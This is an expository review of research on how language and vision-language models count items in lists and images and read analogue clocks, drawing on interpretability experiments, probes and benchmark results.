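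A related task, finding how often the most frequent token occurs, gives a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the weights. For a single layer with h heads and p bits of precision, the product dhp must grow at least in proportion to m or n, whichever is smaller. In the proof, one hypothetical person holds the first half of the list and another holds the second half. They can communicate only through attention, which must carry enough bits to determine whether any token appears in both halves. The argument doesn't extend to networks with several layers, which can spread the information over many positions.

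The experiments support the general trend. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with d between 16 and 64, lists of 50 to 200 tokens and vocabularies of 16 to 512. Errors relative to the expected count rose as the vocabulary grew, until the networks did no better than guessing the average. Larger vectors, more layers and more heads delayed this but did not prevent it. The abstract describes a sharp drop in performance where m passes d, although the detailed results describe a steady decline. Networks trained on lists of 50 tokens also failed on longer lists.

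The same paper tested four pretrained models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters on lists of 5 to 30 numbers. Errors rose with length in all four, though Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini did much better than Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. The researchers attribute the rise in errors to the architecture. Crowding seems an unlikely cause, because each list contained at most eight different numbers and these models' vectors have thousands of dimensions. The gap between models of similar size suggests that training also matters a lot, and the researchers credit the larger share of code, mathematics and synthetic logic data in the training of Qwen and Phi.

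All of these theorems concern a network of fixed size that answers in one pass. A model that writes out its steps runs the network again for every token and can refer back to what it has written. A model that runs code can have the program do the counting. Writing out the steps helps only if the model carries them out correctly. When Yehudai and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B to reason step by step, its errors still grew with length. Once it wrote a Python script and made up the output, giving 10 when the answer was 11. Another time it inserted an extra "2" while going through the list.

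### Splitting a long count into parts

Another proposed limit is the network's depth. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* found that lower layers encode small counts and higher layers encode larger ones. If the count builds up from layer to layer, a large enough count will need more layers than the network has. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this limit in a follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*. They gave models lists of one repeated word, such as "apple, apple, apple", and divided some of the lists into parts with vertical bars. They also varied whether the model gave only the total or wrote steps first. With a divided list, the steps were a subtotal for each part. The table shows accuracy.

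| Model | Items | Plain list, total only | Plain list, with steps | Divided list, total only | Divided list, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21–30 | 13% | 11% | 13% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21–30 | 49% | 34% | 5% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21–30 | 70% | 50% | 5% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

For most of the models, neither change helped much on its own. In Ait Hou and colleagues' tests, telling a model to "count step by step" on a plain list helped far less than telling it to write out the list. The repeated word may be part of the reason, because the last word copied marks the model's place in a list of ten different words but not in a list that repeats "apple" thirty times.

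Dividing the list works because the model's internal count restarts at each bar. Hasani and colleagues copied the activations at single tokens into an otherwise empty counting prompt and recorded which number Qwen 2.5 7B gave. When the activations came from the last item or separator of a part, the model gave the number of items in that part. Setting those activations to zero made the correct subtotal much less likely.

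Another experiment traced how the subtotals determine the answer. One response listed subtotals of 7, 4 and 8, totaling 19, and another listed 5, 6 and 3, totaling 14. When the researchers swapped the internal activations for the two middle subtotals, the totals changed to 21 and 12, as expected if the model adds the subtotals those activations encode. Most remaining errors came from wrong subtotals, and GPT-4o made no addition errors. Without written subtotals, models sometimes gave the size of the largest part as the total. This mistake accounted for 43.6 percent of Llama 3 8B's errors on lists of 11 to 30 items.

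The evidence that depth sets the limit is weaker. The deepest of the three open models counted best, but it was also the largest. Qwen 2.5 Math 7B has as many layers as Qwen 2.5 7B, but its training focused on mathematics. When giving only the total, it scored 95 percent on plain lists of 11 to 20 items and 54 percent on lists of 21 to 30, while the general model scored 38 and 13 percent. Both were nearly always wrong above 30, so there may be a depth limit somewhere in that range, but it can't explain the general model's errors at 15. CountAttend also needs only one layer in principle, so a depth limit would come from the method that models have learned rather than from transformers in general.

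Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, studied what changes inside a model when it reasons before answering. They scattered short records about cities through long passages and asked models how many there were. They compared 12 pairs of models or settings, one with reasoning and one without in each pair. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, median accuracy without reasoning was 100 percent for 3 records, 30 percent for 10 and zero for 20. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across the 12 pairs.

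When Qwen3-8B answered without written reasoning, some of its attention heads spread their attention over all the records. The activations at each record encoded its place in the sequence (first, second and so on), but the activations for different places overlapped so much that, with ten records, a simple classifier identified the right place only 46 percent of the time. This is consistent with a crowded representation. In the written reasoning, heads attended to one record at a time, and the same kind of classifier was right 98 percent of the time.

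The model also seems to use this running count. The researchers took reasoning that listed records without numbering them and copied the activations at one item back to the item before it. Qwen3-8B then skipped a record and continued from the later place in 24 of 30 trials, and never did so in the control trials. But the copied activations also contained the record's content, so the model may have been continuing from a particular city rather than from a number.

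Written steps have their own limit because errors accumulate. If the model misses each record independently with probability γ, it gets all N right with probability

$$(1-\gamma)^N.$$

If a model has an independent 1 percent chance of error on each record, its chance of making no errors is 82 percent for 20 records and 37 percent for 100. Longer passages make each record harder to find, so accuracy falls fastest when the passage is long and the count is high.

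### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

On some tasks, models keep track of much larger counts in a single pass. Many documents in training data, such as old emails and source code, limit lines to a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. In the Anthropic study *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually put the breaks in the right places.

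In the study's main example, lines have at most 50 characters. The current line is 42 characters long and ends in "called". The model predicts that the next word is "aluminum.", which needs ten characters including the space before it. Only eight remain, so the model should break the line. It has to compute this from tokens, which don't come with character counts.

Haiku represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix, with nearly all their variation in six dimensions. A straight line would have to be extremely long to keep 150 positions clearly apart, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise between the two, and neighbouring counts still overlap. Probes that estimated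 the count from the activations were typically off by about five characters.

The way the model computes the count helps explain this error. Several attention heads in the first two layers use the last line break as a reference point. Together they estimate the number of tokens since that break, multiply it by an average token length of about four characters, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. The model itself therefore derives much of the count from position, which bears on the previous section's worry that a probe for a count might be tracking position instead.

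Other heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare the count with the line width. The model represents the width on a separate curve, stored at the line breaks. An attention head multiplies the vectors at two positions by two different matrices before comparing them. In a boundary head, these matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so a count of 42, for example, aligns best with a width slightly above 42. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the line is nearly full. One boundary head responds similarly with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish all the distances that matter.

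The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the expected word. Late in the network, the model represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary fitted to the averages ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't 91 percent of the time. Some errors occur because Haiku doesn't always predict the next word correctly.

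Interventions confirm that the model uses these representations. Removing the six-dimensional representation of the count made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, replacing the values for 42 in just those six dimensions with the values for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

The researchers also used the mechanism to construct "visual illusions", in which added characters mislead the model's count of a line's length. In records of changes to code, the characters "@@" mark a place where that count may need to restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. Most of the 180 character pairs they tested had only a moderate effect, and the few that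 badly disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols common in code.

### The same curve in open models

Other groups have found similar representations in open-weight models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested models on 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters per line. Gemma 2 9B predicted 77.9 percent of the line breaks and Qwen3-8B 62.5 percent. GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, predicted only 19.7 percent, while Pythia-410m, about a quarter of its size, predicted 63.8 percent. T-Tech infers that exposure to formatted text in training matters more than size, though it didn't test this by training models on different data.

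The curves in these models seem to be less precise than Haiku's. The best probe, on Gemma 2 9B, had an R² of 0.868, compared with 0.985 for Haiku. If the counts were spread evenly, the Gemma probe's typical error would be about 16 characters. The signal was strongest in somewhat later layers than in Haiku.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found that the internal counts in Llama 3.1 8B form a helix-like curve, and tested whether making the curve more regular would improve the model. On average, the original model's line breaks missed the target width by 13.5 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning on line breaks reduced this error to 4.6. The researchers trained another version only to move its internal counts closer to an ideal helix, with no feedback on its line breaks, and the error fell to 7.3.

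When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix into the original model, the error only fell to 12.9, so training must also have changed something outside the three dimensions of the helix. A blurred count and poor readout may both contribute to the original model's error, and this experiment doesn't separate them.

The curve doesn't appear for every ordered quantity. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in three open models. They found clean curves when the model could work out the quantity from individual tokens, but representations with more dimensions or no clear structure when it had to combine information across positions or extract it from meaning. Counting scattered items requires combining information across positions, so the success on line breaks may not carry over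 to it.

### An estimate and an exact number

Haiku can keep track of a line's length for 150 characters, while other models miscount much shorter lists of items. This is probably partly because breaking lines requires less precision. In the aluminum example, the word needs ten characters and eight remain. If the model estimated that only three remained, it would still break the line correctly. A small error matters only when the word barely fits or is slightly too long. Training on wrapped text therefore rewards a good estimate, and it provides an enormous number of examples.

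A question about the exact number of characters in the line allows much less error. An answer that was off by five would be wrong, and 41 would be just as wrong as 12. Such questions are also much rarer in ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues deliberately chose a task that is natural for a language model, and they suspect that the mechanism was so clear because the model performs the task well. They don't report asking Haiku for the number of characters, so the contrast relies on comparing different models and tasks.

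Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, come closer to testing the two together. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of a given number of words ending in a given word, and found three attention heads that together respond more strongly as the sentence nears its target length. The same heads are active when the model has to infer a length from earlier examples, such as strings of random characters, and they compare position with length in much the same way as Haiku's boundary heads. When asked for fewer than 11 words, the model almost always wrote exactly the right number. Errors grew slowly for longer targets, and at 24 words the median error was just under four.

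An estimate can thus produce exact answers as long as the model's internal representations of neighbouring counts are far enough apart. In two of the models that Shan and colleagues examined, the average representations of neighbouring counts moved closer together as the count increased. This crowding best explains the gradual decline in accuracy on long lists. It doesn't explain the results of a model like Qwen 2.5 32B, whose accuracy jumped up and down from one list length to the next. Errors that come and go with particular numbers more likely arise when the model turns its estimate into an answer.

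## Counting objects in a picture

To count the objects in a picture, a model first has to tell them apart. A written list of apples reaches a language model already divided into tokens, but an image encoder cuts a picture into patches regardless of where objects begin and end. A miscount can therefore result from a failure to separate the objects, as well as from a crowded representation or a readout failure.

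### The record since 2024

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test, BlindTest, which is modelled on eye exams. Its seven tasks use plain shapes such as lines, circles and squares, and require almost no knowledge of the world. The table shows how often four commercial models answered correctly on the tasks most relevant to counting.

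| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings of two lines (0 to 2) | 33% | 42% | 67% | 43% | 75% |
| Whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 76% | 94% | 86% | 91% |
| Overlapping circles (5 to 9) | 20% | 41% | 20% | 30% | 66% |
| Overlapping pentagons (5 to 9) | 20% | 20% | 24% | 2% | 78% |
| Nested squares (2 to 5) | 25% | 56% | 87% | 65% | 92% |
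| Rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 40% | 39% | 36% | 74% |

The models could count circles that were far apart but struggled when shapes overlapped, nested or shared edges. Adding space between the circles raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy by 63 percentage points. Two models that reason before answering did no better than ordinary models.

Later models made little progress on these tasks. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (Kim, Shimose and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on four of them. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 66 percent on line crossings and 65 percent on overlapping shapes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off, scored 73 and 50 percent. The two papers' results are only roughly comparable, because GPT-4o scored 42 percent on line crossings in the first and 8 percent in the second. A score that far below guessing suggests that the model misunderstood the question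 or that the scoring differed.

Kim and colleagues also ran an automated search for changes to the input that would improve the answers. When they showed GPT-4o a few solved examples along with the picture, its score on line crossings rose from 8 to 59 percent, and Gemini's rose from 73 to 90.5 percent. The lines were the same, so the models must have had much of the necessary information even without the examples. But on overlapping shapes, the best change they found for Gemini added only two percentage points.

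VLMCountBench uses shapes that don't overlap. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on counting triangles, circles and squares on a white background, with 1 to 20 of each type present. The table shows the share of shape types that each of four models counted correctly.

| Model | One type | Two types | Three types |
|---|---|---|---|
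| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60% | 56% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 54% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 39% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 21% | 22% |

The table doesn't fit well with either half of Guo and colleagues' conclusion that models count reliably when there is only one type of shape and fail when types are mixed. The best model got two in five single-type pictures wrong, though usually by a small margin. Most scores did fall when types were mixed, but each added type also brought up to 20 more shapes, so a picture with three types held about three times as many objects as a picture with one. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of mixing types from the effect of adding more shapes.

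The scores for mixed pictures give a model partial credit for each type it counts correctly, so they overstate how often it gets a whole picture right. If Qwen's errors on the three types were independent, it would get all three right in about 9 percent of pictures.

In a test from October 2026, people and AI models saw two opposite views of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured cubes and had to count the cubes of each colour, with no partial credit. Of the 30 people, who saw one object each, 93.3 percent got every colour right. The best of the 16 models, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B, did so for 7.2 percent of objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6 percent, GPT-5 scored 3 percent and Grok 4.20 scored 1 percent. On some other questions about such objects, including whether one would fit in a given container, the best models did better than people.

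The three-dimensional views and the colours both make the task harder. The open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 3 percent on the original task and 52 percent when the researchers laid out the same cubes as flat tiles. Its score rose to 90 percent when they also treated gold and yellow, which the model often confused, as the same colour. With the three-dimensional views, merging those colours only raised the score to 6 percent. So this model can count a dozen coloured squares fairly well, but it can't count coloured cubes when it has to combine two views of a solid object.

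### Evidence for a readout failure

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues concluded that the image encoders capture enough visual information but the language models fail to put it into words. They trained linear probes on the encoders of two small open models, and the probes solved the two-circle and line-crossing tasks with at least 99.47 percent accuracy. But these tasks have only two or three possible answers, so the result doesn't show that the encoders represent larger counts.

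In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested larger counts with pictures of Go boards. They built a small vision-language model from scratch so they could control everything it learned. They first taught its language part to count a given character in a text, up to 99. Then they taught the whole model to count black stones on boards that had no more than 49 of them. The boards also held varying numbers of white stones, so the model couldn't work out the count from how full the board was.

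The model counted characters perfectly up to 99 and stones perfectly up to 49. Its accuracy fell to zero at 50 stones, although it could produce the word for every number up to 99. Its wrong answers clustered at 49 and at small numbers such as 5 and 6, and it sometimes gave no answer.

The researchers then checked whether the encoder still registered the stones. Each stone filled exactly one image patch, so each of the board's 361 points had its own vector $z_i$. They trained a linear probe $f$ to output 1 if a vector came from a black stone and 0 otherwise, and added up the results:

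$$N_H = \sum_{i=1}^{361} f(z_i).$$

This total matched the true number of stones on boards with up to 120 stones, although the probe was trained on boards with at most 49. The model therefore did represent the extra stones internally.

But the probe only detects single stones, which the researchers then count with a formula. A stone at one point looks much the same whether there are 40 others or 100, so it's unsurprising that the probe works on fuller boards. The result shows that the model has what it needs to count 75 stones, but not that anything in the model represents the number 75.

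Another experiment comes closer to testing that. Pang and colleagues trained the model to judge whether a picture and a text contained equal numbers of stones and characters, again with at most 49 stones. On pictures with 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model therefore retains some information about quantity above 49, but a rough estimate would be enough for this task if the unequal pairs differed by several items.

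When Pang and colleagues masked the vectors of one to five stones, the model's answer fell by exactly the number of stones masked. This shows that the model uses those vectors to count, but the test covered only boards within the training range. In 74 percent of cases, the model needed entirely different attention heads to count stones than to count characters. The researchers infer that the model learned two separate number systems and never connected the upper half of the visual one to number words.

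Commercial models don't have such a sharp cut-off in their training, so the researchers repeated the test on Qwen3-VL-32B, a mid-sized open model. They used six-by-six boards with up to 20 black stones and let the model reason in writing. Its accuracy began to fall above five stones and was close to chance above eight. The summed probe was off by less than 0.1 stones on average, which again shows that the model registered the stones but doesn't show that it counted them.

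In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) looked for the count in models' internal representations. They showed seven models one to nine shapes on a black background. The best, PaliGemma 2, was right 75 percent of the time. For the five models that generate text, all with 7 to 10 billion parameters, they trained linear classifiers to predict the count from each layer. On the final vector, these classifiers were almost always right. LLaVA-OneVision's own output layer was about 30 percentage points less accurate on the same vector.

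They then retrained only the output layer. Accuracy on the shapes rose by 17 percentage points on average, from 61 to 78 percent, and by 21 points in InternVL3. This is the strongest evidence for a readout failure in pictures, because the training shapes differed from the test shapes in type and position, and memorising them wouldn't have improved accuracy on the test.

The retraining also suggests that the classifiers' near-perfect scores were too high. A retrained output layer is also a linear readout of the final vector, yet LLaVA-OneVision reached only 81 percent with one. The classifiers probably scored higher because their test was easier. Each arrangement appeared in 24 combinations of shape and colour, so if copies of the same arrangement ended up in both training and test data, a classifier could recognise it without counting. *Counting Circuits* (2026), a study of the components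 that models use for counting, argues more broadly that probes are unreliable on such simple artificial pictures.

On real photographs, retraining the output layer raised accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points on average, to 62 percent. Some of the models' biases also remained. For example, when the question listed the possible answers, models were more accurate on nine objects than on seven or eight, both before and after retraining. Part of the error must therefore arise before the output layer.

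In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) compared probes that predicted the true count, from one to nine, with probes that predicted the model's answer, in four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The true-count probes reached their best accuracy in earlier layers, and the two kinds of probe used largely different directions. Garcia found a similar mismatch in text.

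To test whether the count direction matters, El-Shangiti and colleagues added it to the model's activations. If $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for the number $k$, $y$ is the true count and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, the added direction is

$$\frac{w_y - w_{\hat{y}}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat{y}}\rVert}.$$

For a picture of seven objects that the model had counted as six, this pushes the activations away from six and towards seven. Accuracy rose on all four sets of artificial pictures, while pushing in random directions lowered it. The direction clearly influences the answer, but the researchers used the correct answer to choose it, so the experiment would have worked even if the model had not represented the correct count. A fairer version would push towards whatever number the probe reads from the activations.

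*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) avoids this problem by removing information instead of adding it. Using diagrams of connected nodes, the researchers found the positions where probes worked well and replaced the activations there with their average over all pictures. Qwen3-VL 8B then did much worse on questions such as how many nodes there were. The model therefore uses what is stored at those positions, although the replacement erased everything there, not only the count.

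### Evidence for a crowded representation

The rival explanation is that the objects' representations interfere with each other. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, measured this in three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They showed each model pictures of a single object, such as a red square, and averaged the vectors that the image encoder produced for it. Subtracting the average over all objects and scaling the result to length 1 gives a concept vector:

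$$v_c = \frac{\mu_c - \mu}{\lVert \mu_c - \mu \rVert}.$$

The overlap between two concepts $a$ and $b$ is $v_a^\top v_b$, which is 1 if their vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Objects that shared a colour or a shape overlapped more than objects that shared neither.

The models use these vectors. When the researchers replaced one colour's vector with another's while a model processed a photograph, the model reported the new colour in 85 to 96 percent of cases. In one example, Qwen described a red rose as blue.

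In the main experiment, a visual search, the models saw between 2 and 40 coloured shapes and had to say whether a particular one, such as a purple heart, was among them. For each picture, the researchers took the largest overlap between the target and any other shape. Accuracy fell steadily as this overlap grew, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. When overlap was high, models tended to miss targets and to report ones that weren't there.

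These correlations probably overstate the effect. They come from averages over groups of pictures, which hide most of the variation between individual pictures. A picture with 40 shapes is also more likely than a picture with 3 to contain one that closely resembles the target, so the largest overlap partly reflects the number of shapes. Comparing pictures with equal numbers of shapes would separate the effect of overlap from the effect of number.

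Similar objects seem to interfere with counting as well as search. Alghisi and colleagues asked models to count large magenta circles and added other shapes. Small red stars lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on average, and large red circles lowered it by 23. InternVL3, however, counted better with most kinds of added shapes.

Savietto and colleagues compare these errors with those described by a theory of human vision that Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed in 1980. The theory holds that people combine an object's colour and shape by attending to one object at a time. When their attention is overloaded, they can combine features wrongly, such as seeing a red circle when the picture has a red square and a green circle. Savietto and colleagues argue that vision-language models are prone to the same mistake because they process all the objects together in a single pass.

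If that is right, models should do better when they take the objects one at a time. Reasoning helped in this way in the previous section's text experiments, where Qwen3-8B attended to one record after another, but it has helped less with pictures. On the coloured cubes, reasoning raised the average score of 12 open models only from 0.7 to 1 percent. In VLMCountBench, models were still unreliable when told to count the left half of the picture and then the right half, though the required answer format didn't let them write down subtotals.

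One reason may be that written reasoning usually doesn't make a model process the picture again. Each step reads the same vectors from the encoder, including any overlap between them. A person who looks from one object to the next gets a sharper view of each. Kim and colleagues' best method for Claude Sonnet 4 came closer to this by cutting each picture of crossing lines into three overlapping pieces. They had the model count the crossings in each piece, then subtracted the count for the middle piece from the sum of the other two. Accuracy rose from 66 to 88 percent. That fits the comparison with human attention, although smaller pictures may also have been easier for other reasons.

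### Whether both explanations can hold

Both explanations can be true because they can apply to different steps. A model can record precisely where each stone is, add the stones into an imprecise total, and then convert that total badly into a number word. Qwen3-VL-32B's mistakes on the Go boards fit an error in the middle step. When it counted stones, its answers varied widely around the true number, but when it counted characters, they were often off by exactly one. Pang and colleagues interpret the wide variation as a sign that the model can't connect a precise visual quantity to number words. An imprecise total would produce the same variation, and the summed probe can't rule this out because it never reads a total from the model.

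The balance between readout and representation errors probably depends on the number of objects. With up to nine separate shapes, retraining the output layer corrected nearly half of the errors, so readout is a large part of the problem. For larger numbers, the evidence shows only that the model registers the objects, and a crowded representation of the total seems a more likely cause of errors. Similar or overlapping objects can cause interference even when there are few. The balance also differs between models, since with a retrained output layer PaliGemma 2 was right 89 percent of the time and LLaVA-Interleave only 67 percent.

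The coloured cubes also suggest that a model can learn to state a count without being able to use it elsewhere. A probe on the image vectors that enter Qwen3.5-27B's language model recovered all the colour counts for 65 percent of objects, while the model itself gave them for 3 percent. The probe was more flexible than a linear one and learned from 800 examples, so it may have done some of the counting itself. When the researchers trained the language model on the same number of examples, without changing the encoder, it reached 69 percent. The trained model could still name the most common colours from the pictures only 35 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when it was given its own counts as text.

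All of this internal evidence comes from open models, the largest with about 32 billion parameters. Only scores are available for GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, which have newer successors. The scores show that leading commercial models had the same weakness, but not that it had the same cause.

An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the number of objects, their similarity and their spacing independently. Researchers would test a probe for the total on new arrangements of objects, scoring it only on cases the model got wrong, as Ait Hou and colleagues did with lists. If the failure is in the readout, the probe should stay accurate throughout, and steering the model towards the probe's reading should correct most answers. If the representation is crowded, the probe should get worse as objects overlap more, even when their number stays the same, and no new output layer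 should fix the problem.

The researchers could also push the vectors of similar objects apart after the encoder produces them, without changing the picture. The answers should improve if interference between objects causes the miscount, and stay the same if the fault is only in the output layer.

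## Reading an analogue clock

To read an analogue clock, a model has to measure angles instead of counting objects. Vision-language models have been bad at this for several generations but are now improving quickly, and much of this improvement is visible in the results of one benchmark.

Early in 2025, a team at the University of Edinburgh showed seven models 62 pictures of clocks. The best model, Gemini 2.0, gave exactly the right time for 22.6 percent of them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. That September, Alek Safar launched a larger test, ClockBench. Safar made 180 clocks, five in each of 36 designs, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. The designs vary in numerals, orientation and background, and some are mirror images. A model first has to say whether the clock shows a possible time, and then read the time. 37 of the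 clocks show impossible times. Further questions ask the model to add or subtract time, turn a hand by a given angle and convert between time zones. Most of the clocks are private, so developers can't train on them.

The table shows the best score at four points. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reported the latest one.

| Date | Best model | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
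| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| Late 2025 | Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 High | 50.6% | 90.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7% | 90.7% |

Stanford HAI also gives the March score as 50.1 percent in its list of highlights. That is probably an error, because 91 of 180 clocks is 50.6 percent and no whole number of clocks gives 50.1. The human baseline is rough, since only five people took the original test.

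The first row isn't quite comparable with the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 percent at launch but is listed at 18.9 percent on a later version of the ClockBench leaderboard. The launch scores match fractions of the 143 clocks that show possible times (19 of 143 is 13.3 percent), while the later scores match fractions of all 180 clocks, so Safar probably changed the scoring. Even from 18.9 percent, the best score more than tripled in a year.

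The errors differed in size even more than the scores did. At launch, people's median error was three minutes and the best model's was an hour. The weakest models were off by about three hours, which is what random guessing would give, because a random time is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to six hours off. But when a model read a clock correctly, it nearly always got the follow-up questions right too. The difficulty is therefore in reading the time from the picture rather than in calculating with it.

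### From two angles to a time

A model has to find the hands, tell them apart, estimate their angles and convert the angles to a time. The minute hand moves 6 degrees per minute. The hour hand moves 30 degrees per hour, or half a degree per minute. If $\theta_m$ and $\theta_h$ are their angles clockwise from 12, the minutes $m$ and hours $h$ are

$$m = \frac{\theta_m}{6}, \qquad h = \frac{\theta_h - m/2}{30}.$$

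At 2:35, the minute hand is at 210 degrees and the hour hand is at 77.5. The formulas give $m = 35$ and $h = (77.5 - 17.5)/30 = 2$. Small errors in the angles have little effect. Misjudging the minute hand by 6 degrees changes the answer by one minute, and misjudging the hour hand by 10 degrees doesn't change it if the model rounds $h$ to the nearest whole number.

The model could also measure both angles perfectly but mistake the longer hand for the shorter one. It would then get $m = 77.5/6 \approx 13$ and $h = (210 - 6.5)/30 \approx 6.8$, which rounds to 7. The answer would be 7:13, which is 4 hours and 38 minutes off. If the hands are of similar length, the model may have misjudged them by only a few pixels. The error is detectable because at 7:13 the hour hand should be 6.5 degrees past the 7, and the hand taken for the hour hand points straight at the 7. To notice this, the model has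 to measure the angle to within a few degrees.

The same mistake occurs outside benchmarks. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that reads scanned cognitive tests, including patients' clock drawings. On one drawing, with hands of nearly equal length pointing at 12 and 4, the model answered 4:00 instead of 12:20. This error is easier to excuse because a real hour hand would be a third of the way from 12 to 1 at 12:20. If the patient drew it pointing exactly at 12, the angles fit 4:00 better.

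### Which step fails

In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (2025), Fu, González and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on computer-generated clocks showing 150 random times. The clocks had ordinary faces, distorted dials, or thin hands with arrowheads. They then fine-tuned the model on 300 more images of each kind and tested it again. The table shows the average error.

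| Clock | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 minutes | 34 seconds |
| Distorted dial | 23 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 62 minutes | 48 minutes |

The thin hands caused more trouble than the distorted dial, though a person might expect the opposite, because they made the model mix up the hour and minute hands. It did this on 45 of the 144 thin-handed clocks that the researchers could classify. The average error on those 45 was 2 hours and 48 minutes, compared with 15 minutes on the other 99, so the clocks with mixed-up hands account for about 84 percent of the total error across the 144. The model never confused the hands on the ordinary clocks, and Fu and colleagues infer that it relies too much on thickness to tell the hands apart.

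Even without a mix-up, the model's errors were larger on thin-handed clocks than on ordinary ones. To check whether thin hands were harder to see, the researchers showed the model a single hand pointing to each of the 60 minute marks. The average error was 6.5 degrees for an ordinary hand and 8.1 for a thin one, too small a difference to explain the gap. Fu and colleagues suggest that confusion about one part of the picture also makes the model worse at judging the rest. GPT-4.1's error for the hour hand on a complete ordinary clock was only 2.4 degrees, lower than its error for a single ordinary hand. The comparison is loose because the single-hand question had a different format, but it is consistent with the model having learned what whole clock faces look like better than it has learned to measure the angle of a line.

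*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* (2026), an informal report with Claude Opus 4.7 as co-author, tests the steps of clock reading separately on Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one experiment, instead of a clock, the models saw a half-circle of letters and a single pointer, and had to name the letter it pointed at. When the pointer reached the letters, Opus was right in all 185 trials and Sonnet in 94 percent. When it stopped at three quarters of the distance, Opus was right 51 percent of the time and Sonnet 47 percent. At half the distance, Opus was right 53 percent of the time and Sonnet 27 percent.

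This matters for clocks because the hour hand usually stops well short of the numerals. Opus's perfect score with the long pointer doesn't prove that it can measure angles, because a model can solve that version by naming the letter that touches the tip. With the short pointer, it has to extend the line. Some of Opus's errors there were as large as 180 degrees, meaning that it chose the letter at the opposite end, and a slightly imprecise estimate of the angle wouldn't cause an error that large.

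*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) tested a related skill by asking Qwen2.5-VL-32B which of a set of dots a short line pointed at. People also make systematic errors on this task. Linear probes recovered the line's angle with an average error of 2.2 degrees in the image encoder and 2.4 degrees at the point where the image vectors enter the language model. On a clock, a 2.4-degree error would misplace the minute hand by less than half a minute. The model's answers, however, were six to eight times further off than the probe's estimate of the dot.

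For a single line, this looks like a readout failure. But the researchers trained the probes on only 68 similar images with one line each, and a clock has two or three hands whose representations may interfere. Claude's errors with short pointers may also arise at a different place.

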